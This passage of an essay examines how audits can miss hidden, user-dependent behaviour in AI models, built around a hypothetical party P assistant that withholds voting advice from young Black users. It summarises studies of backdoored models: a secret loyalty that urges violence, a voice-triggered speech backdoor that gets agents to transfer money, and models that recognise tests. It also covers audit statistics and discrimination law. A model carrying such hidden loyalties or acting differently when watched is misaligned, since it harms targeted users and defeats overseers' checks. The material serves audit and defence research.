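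In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger built a hidden loyalty into three versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Because they built it themselves, they knew exactly what an audit should find. Each version favours one politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user seems to hold extreme views that would help A, the model encourages the user to act on them, even through sabotage or violence. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

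In the paper's examples, the model gave practical help to a user who wanted A's enemies dealt with permanently. When another user supported A and felt helpless about the news, the model suggested joining an advocacy group. It refused to help a third user, who was willing to go to extremes for a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger measured how often the loyalty appeared when it should and how often it stayed hidden when it should. They called the first the activation rate and the second selectivity:

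*r* = (activations) / (conversations with the right views and the right politician)

*s* = 1 − (activations) / (conversations with the wrong views or the wrong politician)

They calculated *s* separately for views and for politicians. All three models had an activation rate of about 70%. Selectivity was 97.5% to 98.5% for views and 99% to 100% for politicians. The true activation rates are probably slightly lower, because the language model that judged the conversations made five mistakes in a check of 50, all false positives. On ordinary requests, the models behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

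These models come closer to party P's assistant than DeepSeek-R1 does. Their loyalty was built in deliberately, and it depends on what the user seems to be like, since users did not have to declare themselves extremists. But the users' requests also contained their views, so the model could respond to a violent request without forming any impression of the user. Party P's assistant has to give two people different answers to the same question, and Lamerton and Roger did not test whether a model can learn to do that.

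They did find that a loyalty is harder to train than a simple backdoor. A model they trained to give one fixed reply to one fixed phrase did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. This fits what Kwon expected, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from judging the user, because the loyal model also had to learn a much more complicated response.

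### What the auditors could find

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models. They used five static techniques, whose prompts don't adapt to the model's answers. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private notes, removed the chat format so that it continued a text, or let it write the user's side of the conversation too. They made 30 attempts with each technique and varied how much the auditor knew. The table gives the share of attempts that exposed the loyalty.

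| What the auditor knew | Model size | Direct questions | All five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | All three | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | All three | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | All three | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 1.5 billion | 10% | 4.7% |
| | 7 billion | 17% | 3.3% |
| | 32 billion | 10% | 6.0% |
| Both | 1.5 billion | 7% | 4.7% |
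| | 7 billion | 13% | 13.3% |
| | 32 billion | 33% | 16.7% |

The paper's figures show that direct questions exposed the loyalty of the 7-billion-parameter model in 5 of 30 attempts once the auditors named the principal, A. The untrained versions of Qwen never produced a matching confession, so these were not lucky guesses. Forethought's summary of the study, that direct interrogation never succeeded even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure, is true only for auditors who didn't know the principal. Most auditors would be in that position, because they would have to start without a suspicion to confirm.

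The third row seems discouraging for anyone who suspects that party P's assistant mistreats young Black voters but doesn't know who benefits. Auditors who knew which users would activate the loyalty still found nothing. However, the static techniques mostly involve asking about the loyalty instead of imitating those users. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that can play a user over a whole conversation, and it failed at this level too. Petri hadn't been given A's name, and the loyalty appears only when the user wants to help A.

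Party P's assistant doesn't have that limitation, because a voter can ask how to register without mentioning any party. An auditor who wrote convincingly as a young Black voter could trigger the omission without having heard of party P. When a loyalty depends on who the user is, knowing the affected group may therefore be more useful than these results suggest.

Even when Petri was given both the principal and the condition, its results had to be compared with those from an untrained model. It activated the loyalty in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20, apparently because it went along with extreme requests in general. An auditor who had tested only the loyal model could easily have concluded, correctly, that it was loyal, but based on answers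 that the untrained model also gave.

To check that the loyalty was specifically to A, Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in A's place. The static techniques produced evidence of loyalty in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) for A and in 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores were higher for A on three of four measures. These samples are so small that the gap between 9 hits and 4 could be chance. The selectivity results are stronger, since users with extreme views about eight other politicians activated each model at most once in 100 conversations.

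The swap did not work when Petri was given only the principal's identity, because Petri then rarely triggered the loyalty for anyone. A matched control can show whom the behaviour favours only if the auditor can trigger that behaviour.

A less selective version of the model would have been easier to catch, because an auditor could have found its loyalty by chance while testing a politician similar to A. This version activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled A. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and none of 11 about another. It also activated in 39% of conversations with extreme users who opposed A. A crude rule about young Black voters might similarly affect other young or Black voters, though a careful attacker could probably prevent this.

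*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* also reports a later re-test of the smallest model. Static detection was 0% before the auditor knew the principal and 10% afterwards, although the model was much less selective than in the original tests.

### Checking the training data

Checking the training data was the most successful defence. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models, with loyalty examples making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. All three still became loyal, with activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5%. When the auditor knew only the principal, no static technique caught them in more than 1 of 30 attempts.

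The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each set and rate how concerning they were as training data.

| Loyalty examples in the data | Given the highest rating | Of these, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty examples, so Haiku gave the highest rating to roughly a third to a half of those examples. That rate is enough, because a single example could start an investigation and a developer would check far more than 100 conversations.

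But these examples encouraged political violence, which almost any monitor should flag. Party P's examples would be polite, accurate answers about voter registration with one line missing. A monitor would have to compare many conversations to detect that the line was missing only when the user seemed young and Black.

### The July 2026 hackathon

Participants built and audited models like these at Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* from 24 to 26 July 2026. xero91 released ten small models in *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, with principals of five kinds: nation states, corporations, an AI executive, a political leader and ideologies. Each model's answers favour its principal's position on one narrow topic without stating the reason. The models' activation rates ranged from 50% to 100%.

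The best black-box technique detected these models in 20% to 80% of attempts, far more often than the static techniques detected Lamerton and Roger's models. These rates are very rough, because all are multiples of 20%, which suggests that each is based on only five attempts. The models should also be easier to catch, because anyone who asks about the right topic can see the bias. The same is true of a model from Teachafy that leans towards Amazon's cloud service when a user asks which provider to choose. Its maker suggests asking both it and the original model a neutral question and comparing the answers.

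*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes another participant's audit of a model that the organisers had supplied. The model denied having any hidden loyalty when asked. The participant then gave it identical business and legal scenarios, changing only the name of the company. It recommended strict scrutiny for one company, but for the other it made excuses and offered advice on public relations. This is a sensible way to look for a principal, but the post gives no rates and doesn't compare the model with an untrained one, which might have favoured the same company. The user also stayed the same, so the audit couldn't have found a rule like party P's.

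### One person's voice

In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues published the closest demonstration of a hidden behaviour that depends on who is using the model. In *You Are the Trigger*, they altered speech models to misbehave for one person and work normally for nearly everyone else. The trigger is that person's voice, so the person doesn't have to give a name or say anything in particular.

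Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. An altered version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, replaced Dench's words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of recordings it had not been trained on, and did the same for other speakers in 1.7% of recordings. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and zero. The attack was less reliable for four other actors, with success rates of 50% to 68% on Whisper.

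A fixed phrase would soon expose the attack, but the researchers also trained Whisper to make a much smaller change, reversing the meaning of Dench's words by adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 1.6% for other speakers. Party P's rule similarly leaves most of the output correct and makes one small change that affects only the target.

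In a third version, the speech model added an instruction to transfer $5,000 to the end of what Dench had said. The researchers passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. When a transcript contained the instruction, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 95% of cases, depending on the agent and the speech model. The agents were unaltered, so an auditor who tested only them would have found no backdoor.

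Stating an identity would be useless in an audit of these speech models, because the model would still receive the auditor's own voice. Ambilduke and colleagues found that speech models often recognised a speaker's gender but made little use of it. Krčo and colleagues show that an attacker can train a model to act on a speaker's voice, at least when the target is one person.

They did not try to target a group. Speakers who shared Dench's accent or gender seldom triggered the altered models. The largest version of Whisper made 22 mistakes on speakers with her accent, all on the same two people. The models seem to have learned to recognize a particular voice, whereas a rule for young Black voters would have to work for thousands of different voices. These models are also backdoored, like the simpler version of party P's assistant.

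The alterations made Whisper worse at ordinary transcription. On one standard test, its share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 13.2% with the fixed phrase and to 19.7% with the reversed meanings. A customer who compared it with the original would notice that something was wrong but probably wouldn't know what. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who expected this defence could get around it.

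## How much can a stated-identity audit miss?

If a model's hidden behaviour appears only when users imply a trait, an auditor who states the trait will not find it, however many questions she asks. Cues that imply the trait can trigger the behaviour, but an audit that uses them often measures only a fraction of it, because the model infers the trait in only some conversations. The calculations below show how much each kind of audit misses, using invented rates for party P's assistant.

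### Diluted differences

Suppose that the assistant's behaviour depends only on the attribute it infers. It gives incomplete advice to a share *b* of all users by ordinary mistake. Among users it takes to be young and Black, the share is higher by *t*, the true effect. If it makes that inference in a share *i* of conversations, the share of incomplete answers is

*p* = *b* + *t* × *i*

An auditor compares conversations with cues, where the inference rate is *i*₁, to conversations without them, where it is *i*₀. Subtracting one share from the other removes *b*:

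*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *t* × (*i*₁ − *i*₀)

The auditor therefore observes the true effect multiplied by the difference in inference rates. Suppose *b* is 10% and the true effect, *t*, is 20 percentage points. If the assistant takes the user to be young and Black in 60% of conversations with cues and 10% of those without, it gives incomplete advice in 22% of conversations with cues and 12% of those without. The auditor sees a gap of 10 points, half the true effect. If weaker cues raise the inference rate only to 20%, the assistant gives incomplete advice in 14% of conversations with cues, and the gap falls to 2 points, a tenth of the true effect.

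Small gaps need many more answers. A standard formula for the number of independent answers in each arm (each group of test conversations) is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table also includes two stated-identity audits, which compare "I am a young Black voter" with "I am a young White voter" and assume the model treats both statements as true.

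| Audit | Inference rates | Incomplete advice | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity, if the rule applies however the model learns the trait | 100% and 0% | 30% and 10% | 59 |
| Strong cues | 60% and 10% | 22% and 12% | 218 |
| Weak cues | 20% and 10% | 14% and 12% | 4,435 |
| Stated identity, if the rule applies only to implied traits | 100% and 0% | 10% and 10% | No number is enough |

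The first row shows why an audit would state identities. If the assistant treated stated and implied traits alike, the statement would be the strongest possible cue and the most efficient test. In the last row, which party P's builder would aim for, the true effect is zero whenever the user has declared her race, so a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around zero.

The answers also have to be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt usually aren't. If an auditor collects 10 answers to each of 22 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.3, the 220 answers are equivalent to only 220 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 59, independent ones. The auditor could then easily miss the 10-point gap.

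Auditors can check what a test can detect by planting a difference of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in an audit of five models that judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. When they planted a gap of 0.50 places in the patient rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. None of their 36 main comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the planted gaps give some idea of how large a bias the audit could have missed.

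### Recovering the true effect

An auditor who knows the inference rates can reverse the dilution by dividing:

*t* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (*i*₁ − *i*₀)

With strong cues this is 10 points divided by 0.5, and with weak cues it is 2 points divided by 0.1. Both give 20 points, but at the sample sizes in the table, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, even if the auditor knows the inference rates exactly.

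Statisticians call this the Wald ratio. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) works out when the ratio is valid for experiments on people, in which a name, photograph or accent changes the race that a decision-maker perceives. The ratio gives the average effect among cases where the cue changes that perception. For a chatbot, these are the conversations in which the cues change what it infers. The effect could be larger or smaller in other conversations, such as those where the model would have made the same inference without the cues.

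Many studies of human decision-makers never measure what they perceived. Leavitt shows that the difference in outcomes, when not divided by the change in perception, has the right sign but understates the effect, and suggests trying a range of values for that change. If an auditor of party P's assistant found a gap of 2 points and knew only that her cues had raised the inference rate by between 5 and 50 points, the true effect would be between 4 and 40 points.

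The same reasoning weakens null results. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four job candidates and could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants. But they signaled race only through names and did not measure whether the models inferred race from them. If the names changed the inferred race in only a fifth of cases, the penalty in those cases could be as large as 0.26 places.

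All of this assumes that the cues affect behaviour only through what the model infers about the user. Dialect may well break this assumption, because a model can judge it harshly without inferring the writer's race, as Llama 3.1 8B seemed to. A model might also misread the question. Suppose the true effect of the inference is a 20-point rise in incomplete advice. If dialect raises the inference rate from 10% to 20% and misreading separately adds 2 points of incomplete advice, the observed gap is 4 points. Dividing that by the 10-point rise in the inference rate gives an estimated effect of 40 points, twice the true one. Direct effects like this distort the estimate less when the cues are stronger. With cues that raised the inference rate by 50 points, the same 2 points of misreading would give an estimate of 24 points.

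Dialect can suggest things other than race. Leavitt doesn't count this as an error when the other impressions change along with perceived race, because they may be part of what it means to treat someone as Black. The ratio fails if the cue changes those impressions while perceived race stays the same. For example, the assistant might give the student a shorter answer because it infers from her dialect that she is less educated, without changing its guess about her race.

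The inference rate is hard to measure. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe on Gemma gave a far higher rate than direct questions did, so an auditor who divided by the rate from direct questions would estimate a much larger effect.

### Behaviour that seldom appears

A loyalty could be much narrower than party P's, and act only on young Black voters in one closely fought county. An auditor who replayed a broad sample of conversations might never include such a voter. Let *q* be the share of test conversations that contain the right cues, and *r* the share of those in which the behaviour appears. One conversation triggers it with probability *qr* and fails to with probability 1 − *qr*. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is

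P(miss) = (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 70%, roughly the activation rate of the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an auditor who runs 1,000 conversations still has a 50% chance of triggering nothing. She needs about 4,280 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one activation. If every conversation contained the right cues, three would be enough. In a stated-identity audit of a rule that ignores stated traits, *q* is zero, so the audit is certain to miss the rule no matter how many conversations she runs.

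An auditor can trigger the behaviour without noticing it. If the assistant also mistakenly gives incomplete advice to 10% of users, the auditor would have about 428 accidental omissions and three deliberate ones, with nothing to tell them apart.

The formula treats every suitable conversation as equally likely to trigger the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) let the probability vary from one query to the next. They estimate it for each query, even when the behaviour never appears in an ordinary test, and use the ten highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

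This could help with behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as queries get closer to the trigger. It would probably help less with party P's rule, since a carefully trained model might show no trace of the behaviour until it inferred the right attribute. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones, which isn't true of prompts that begin with a declaration of race.

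### Combinations of traits

The calculations so far treat "young and Black" as a single attribute. If the model has to infer both traits, and independently infers each from its cues 60% of the time, it infers both only 36% of the time. If it also infers each trait 10% of the time without cues, the gap shrinks to 7 points and the auditor needs 375 answers per arm instead of 218.

Varying race alone could make the gap harder to detect. If half of the auditor's Black test users were young and the rule didn't apply to the rest, the 10-point gap would shrink to 5 points, and she would need 775 answers per arm to detect it.

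An auditor who hasn't guessed the right combination of traits has to test many. *K* two-valued traits define 2^*K* kinds of user, so six traits define 64. At 218 answers each, the audit needs nearly 14,000. But comparing one reference group with the other 63 at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 63 prevents most of these and raises the requirement to about 490 answers per group, or 31,000 in all. This is feasible, since Vohra and Ravikiran made more than 40,000 requests in their study. But with the weak cues, the total would be nearly 640,000.

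Some traits are also hard to vary separately. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) points out that names that signal race also signal socio-economic status. An auditor who compares Black and White names may therefore also be comparing rich and poor users, and would have to vary class separately to find out which trait mattered.

### False alarms

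Instead of comparing groups, an auditor could have another model read real conversations and flag any that look manipulative. The difficulty is that almost all the conversations are innocent. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested this with ten kinds of covert influence, including political manipulation and hidden advertising. They calculated precision, the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative, using Bayes' rule:

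Precision = *T*π / [*T*π + *F*(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of all answers that are manipulative, *T* is the share of those that the judge flags, and *F* is the share of non-manipulative answers that it flags. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind of manipulation to look for, *T* was 88% and *F* was 10%. Without that information, they were 80% and 19%. OpenAI's o3, also without that information, had a lower *F* (3%) but flagged only 48% of the manipulative answers. Putting these averages into the formula gives the following precision.

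| Share of answers that are manipulative | GPT-4.1, told what to look for | GPT-4.1, not told | o3, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 18% | 46% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The last row uses the rate from the rare loyalty above, 70% of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, even a judge told what to look for would raise more than 160 alarms for each real case. The test was also fairly easy, because Srivastav and colleagues had models express the manipulation openly in a single answer, and Party P's omission would be harder to spot.

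An unreliable judge does much less damage to a comparison between groups. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both arms, its false alarms largely cancel out, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *T* − *F*. With GPT-4.1's better figures, a 10-point gap becomes 7.8 points, and the auditor needs 457 answers per arm instead of 218. But a judge that was harsher on conversations in dialect would create a gap of its own, so the auditor should give it the assistant's answers without the user's messages.

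### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises an audit can behave well until it is over. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores show how well models can spot a test when asked, but a model might not consider the question unprompted.

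A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. Probes on the models' activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The real prompts came from ordinary chats and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty, so the probes may have partly detected a difference in subject.

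It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open models. The question is different for a model with a planted loyalty, because its builder could train it to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

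A bare identity statement may lead a model to respond as if it were being tested. Few real voters would begin with one, but published fairness tests often do, and models may have been trained on those tests. The closest experiment is in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), which asked six open models to continue texts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender explicitly or included test-like instructions, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". This fits what Gao and Kreiss call a "testing mode", but mentioning gender also changes the subject of the prompt, which could itself affect the pronouns. The experiment didn't involve users stating their own identity.

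Audits that show several people side by side make the contrast even more obvious. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different circumstances, which disguised the test, the gap was $121.

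Lukk suspected that models behave better when they recognise an audit, but Vohra and Ravikiran's results give reason to doubt this. When asked in an open-ended question what a prompt was for, the models they tested called 89% of the obvious comparisons fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They also gave this answer for 89% of comparisons in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked candidates equally in these comparisons as well as the obvious ones, so the equal treatment may just reflect identical applications. An auditor who states one identity per conversation also makes the test less obvious than one who shows four names at once.

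If party P's assistant recognised half of the conversations in each arm as tests and behaved well in those, strong cues would produce incomplete advice in 16% of answers, against 11% in the comparison arm, and the auditor would need 730 answers per arm instead of 218. If it recognised all of them, cues would reveal no more than a stated identity.

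## What does discrimination law say about proxies and perceived traits?

People have discriminated against groups without naming them for well over a century, and courts have developed rules to deal with this. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, acting on a guess about someone's race can count as acting on race. These rules offer limited help against party P, because discrimination law protects only certain traits in certain settings, and a chatbot's advice about voter registration may fall outside them.

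### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason.

*Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), abridged by Teaching American History, shows how the Supreme Court came to recognise disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that only White employees had held. White applicants met these requirements far more often, largely because Black applicants had gone to inferior, segregated schools. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. It still lost, because employees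 without diplomas were doing the same jobs well and it couldn't show that the requirements were related to the work. The Court held that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

An audit of party P's assistant measures consequences. If a law on disparate impact applied, the assistant's supplier would have to justify a large enough gap between Black and White users. De la Fuente and colleagues found worse election answers in Spanish, which would be a case of this kind. Party P's rule is disparate treatment, but proving that requires showing why the gap exists.

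### Neutral words with a racial aim

In 1910, Oklahoma began to require a literacy test for voters but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1866, along with their descendants. The exemption didn't mention race, but very few Black Americans could vote then, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting. The Supreme Court could find no other reason for choosing that date and struck the exemption down in *Guinn v. United States* (1915).

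A proxy doesn't need to match a race exactly. Hawaii allowed only descendants of people living on the islands in 1778 to vote for a state agency's trustees. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Hawaii was using ancestry as a proxy for race. The state argued that the rule left out some people of the same race, but the Court replied that this did not make the rule neutral. Party P's rule would similarly miss Black voters whom the assistant failed to recognise.

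Correlation with a protected trait is not enough to show discrimination, however. Hazen Paper fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that his pension required. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination. Older workers tend to have served longer, but a younger employee can also have ten years of service. The Court added that an employer could be discriminating by age if it targeted employees close to earning a pension because it assumed they were old.

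The Court had applied similar reasoning to sex in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen the preference because it harmed women, not in spite of that harm. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, concludes that under this approach a neutral trait is a proxy only if someone intends to use it to select by sex or race.

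The case closest to party P's plot concerns a 2013 North Carolina election law. The legislature requested data on how voters of different races used various voting practices, then restricted those that Black voters used disproportionately. In *North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP v. McCrory* (2016), a federal appeals court held that targeting Black voters because they tend to support the other party is racial discrimination, even if the aim is only to win elections. Party P could also argue that it only wanted to win elections, but on this reasoning that defence would fail.

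But *Guinn*, *Rice*, *Feeney* and *McCrory* all concerned government action. The constitutional rules in these cases generally don't bind a private civic group or the company that supplies its chatbot.

### What makes something a proxy?

Courts often don't need to define "proxy" when they have evidence of intent. A definition matters more when a computer system finds a useful pattern and nobody knows what that pattern reflects.

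Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it disproportionately harms a protected group. This can happen because someone wants to harm the group, or because the protected trait predicts something the discriminator cares about and no permitted data captures it more directly.

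In one example, a life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not using it as a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black, because membership would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

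This suggests a statistical test. Let *Y* be the outcome of interest, *X* the neutral feature and *R* the protected trait. An auditor first estimates how much *Y* changes with *X* alone, and calls this *b*. She then adds *R* to the regression:

*Y* = *a* + *b*′*X* + *cR*

Here *b*′ is the difference that *X* still makes among people with the same *R*, and *c* is the difference that *R* makes among people with the same *X*. The two estimates are related by

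*b* = *b*′ + *cd*

where *d* is how much more common the trait is among people with the feature. The product *cd* is the part of the feature's predictive power that comes from the trait.

Suppose that users who mention a certain college are 30 percentage points less likely than others to vote for party P. Being Black lowers that likelihood by 40 points among people with the same college background, and the share of Black users is 60 points higher among those who mention the college. Race then accounts for 40 × 0.6 = 24 of the 30 points, so the college is useful to party P mainly as a proxy for race. If an interest in student debt predicted votes just as well among people of the same race, it would not be a proxy for race by this test, even if Black users mentioned it more often. (All these figures are invented.)

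Prince and Schwarcz expect unintentional proxy discrimination to be almost inevitable when software can't use a directly predictive trait. If a developer removes the obvious proxies, the software uses less obvious ones. Similarly, if a model's only goal were to help party P, training it not to consider race might lead it to rely on colleges, neighbourhoods or turns of phrase instead.

Hellman objects that the definition misses cases many people would call proxy discrimination. In one of her examples, a bank's software has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes predict repayment largely because they reflect wealth and income, so they would still help predict it after the bank controlled for race.

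Her objection only partly succeeds. She says Prince and Schwarcz require the feature's predictive power to come *only* from the protected trait, but their definition says "at least in part". A postcode that lost some of its predictive power after controlling for race could therefore qualify. But if wealth and income explained the whole connection, the postcode would not qualify, and people who see the bank's practice as modern redlining would still find the definition too narrow.

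Hellman also describes a theory by the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Postcodes are a clear example because of housing segregation. The theory works less well for Facebook groups about genetic disease, which people would probably join even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

Hellman thinks each of these accounts describes a real use of the word "proxy", and that the word's meaning can't settle which is right. It is more useful to ask whether a decision based on the neutral feature should need as strong a justification as one based on the protected trait. Answering that requires a view about what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) also found that writers who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about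 whether it depends on statistics, causes or intentions.

Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that American law has no clear test for proxies and proposes comparing the available decision tools. The tool whose variables, taken together, were the weakest proxies for protected traits would pass. Auditors could apply this test more easily than one based on history or intention. But the best of several bad tools would also pass unless lawmakers capped how strong the proxies could be, which Fagan suggests they could do over time.

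These disagreements matter mostly for unplanned behaviour. If party P chose dialect and college as cues because they indicate race, its rule would probably count as proxy discrimination under all three accounts. Whether the ordinary prejudice against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found also counts could depend on which account is used.

### Acting on a guess

The assistant only guesses that the student is Black. The employer in the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.E.O.C. v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc.* (2015) also acted on a guess. Samantha Elauf wore a headscarf to a job interview at a clothing shop and did not say why. The interviewer assumed she was Muslim and would need to wear it at work, and a manager rejected her because headscarves broke the company's dress rules.

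A lower court had ruled for Abercrombie because Elauf never told the company that she needed an exception, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. As the law blog Religion Clause (2015) reports, Justice Scalia treated motive and knowledge as separate matters. An employer who knows about a religious practice but rejects the applicant for another reason has not broken this rule. An employer who rejects her to avoid accommodating the practice may have broken it, even if it only suspects that she would need an exception. According to Ogletree's *Supreme Court Rules Employer's Motive, Not Knowledge, Decides Disparate Treatment Claims*, an employer may not make a religious practice, "confirmed or otherwise", a factor in its decision.

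The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by rejecting someone for wearing a headscarf without suspecting that she wears it for religious reasons. Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar question because it rated African American English as less articulate, although it seldom inferred that a user was Black. A court that required at least a suspicion of the trait might not treat this as discrimination because of race.

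Abercrombie's guess was also correct. American courts have disagreed about whether the same law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, protects someone when the employer is wrong about their race or religion.

British law is clearer. Lisa Coffey, a police officer with some hearing loss, applied to transfer from the Wiltshire police to the Norfolk police. She had worked on the front line for years without difficulty, and her hearing loss was too mild to count as a disability. As Bryan explains in *Discrimination because of perceived disability*, Norfolk's medical adviser recommended testing her at work, but Norfolk refused the transfer, partly because it feared her hearing would get worse and she would have to leave front-line duty.

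In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v. Coffey* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that Norfolk had directly discriminated against Coffey because of a perceived disability. The decision-maker must believe that the person has every feature in the legal definition of the trait, but doesn't need to know that the law calls it a disability. Norfolk had in effect believed that Coffey had a progressive condition, and a stereotype about that condition had influenced its decision. The same principle applies to race. Bryan cites an example from the official notes to the Equality Act 2010, in which an employer rejects a White man because the employer thinks, from his African-sounding name, that he is Black. He could sue for race discrimination.

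The protection for perceived disability may not extend to every kind of claim. Braier, in *The Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey*, points to a footnote in which the court doubted that a perceived disability is enough under a separate rule against treating someone badly because of a consequence of their disability.

Coffey's case depended on what a human decision-maker believed. With party P's assistant, the person who planted the rule has never encountered the student, and the only inference about her happens inside the model. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI system can't intentionally discriminate on its own. A court that agreed could still find that the person who planted the rule intended to discriminate, and treat the model as that person's way of finding targets.

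### How close must a proxy be?

European law separates direct from indirect discrimination roughly as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. The main difference is that direct discrimination, unlike disparate treatment, doesn't require intent. As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, a defendant can sometimes justify indirect discrimination as a reasonable way to achieve a legitimate aim, but can almost never justify direct discrimination. Whether a defendant can justify using a proxy therefore depends largely on whether that use counts as direct discrimination.

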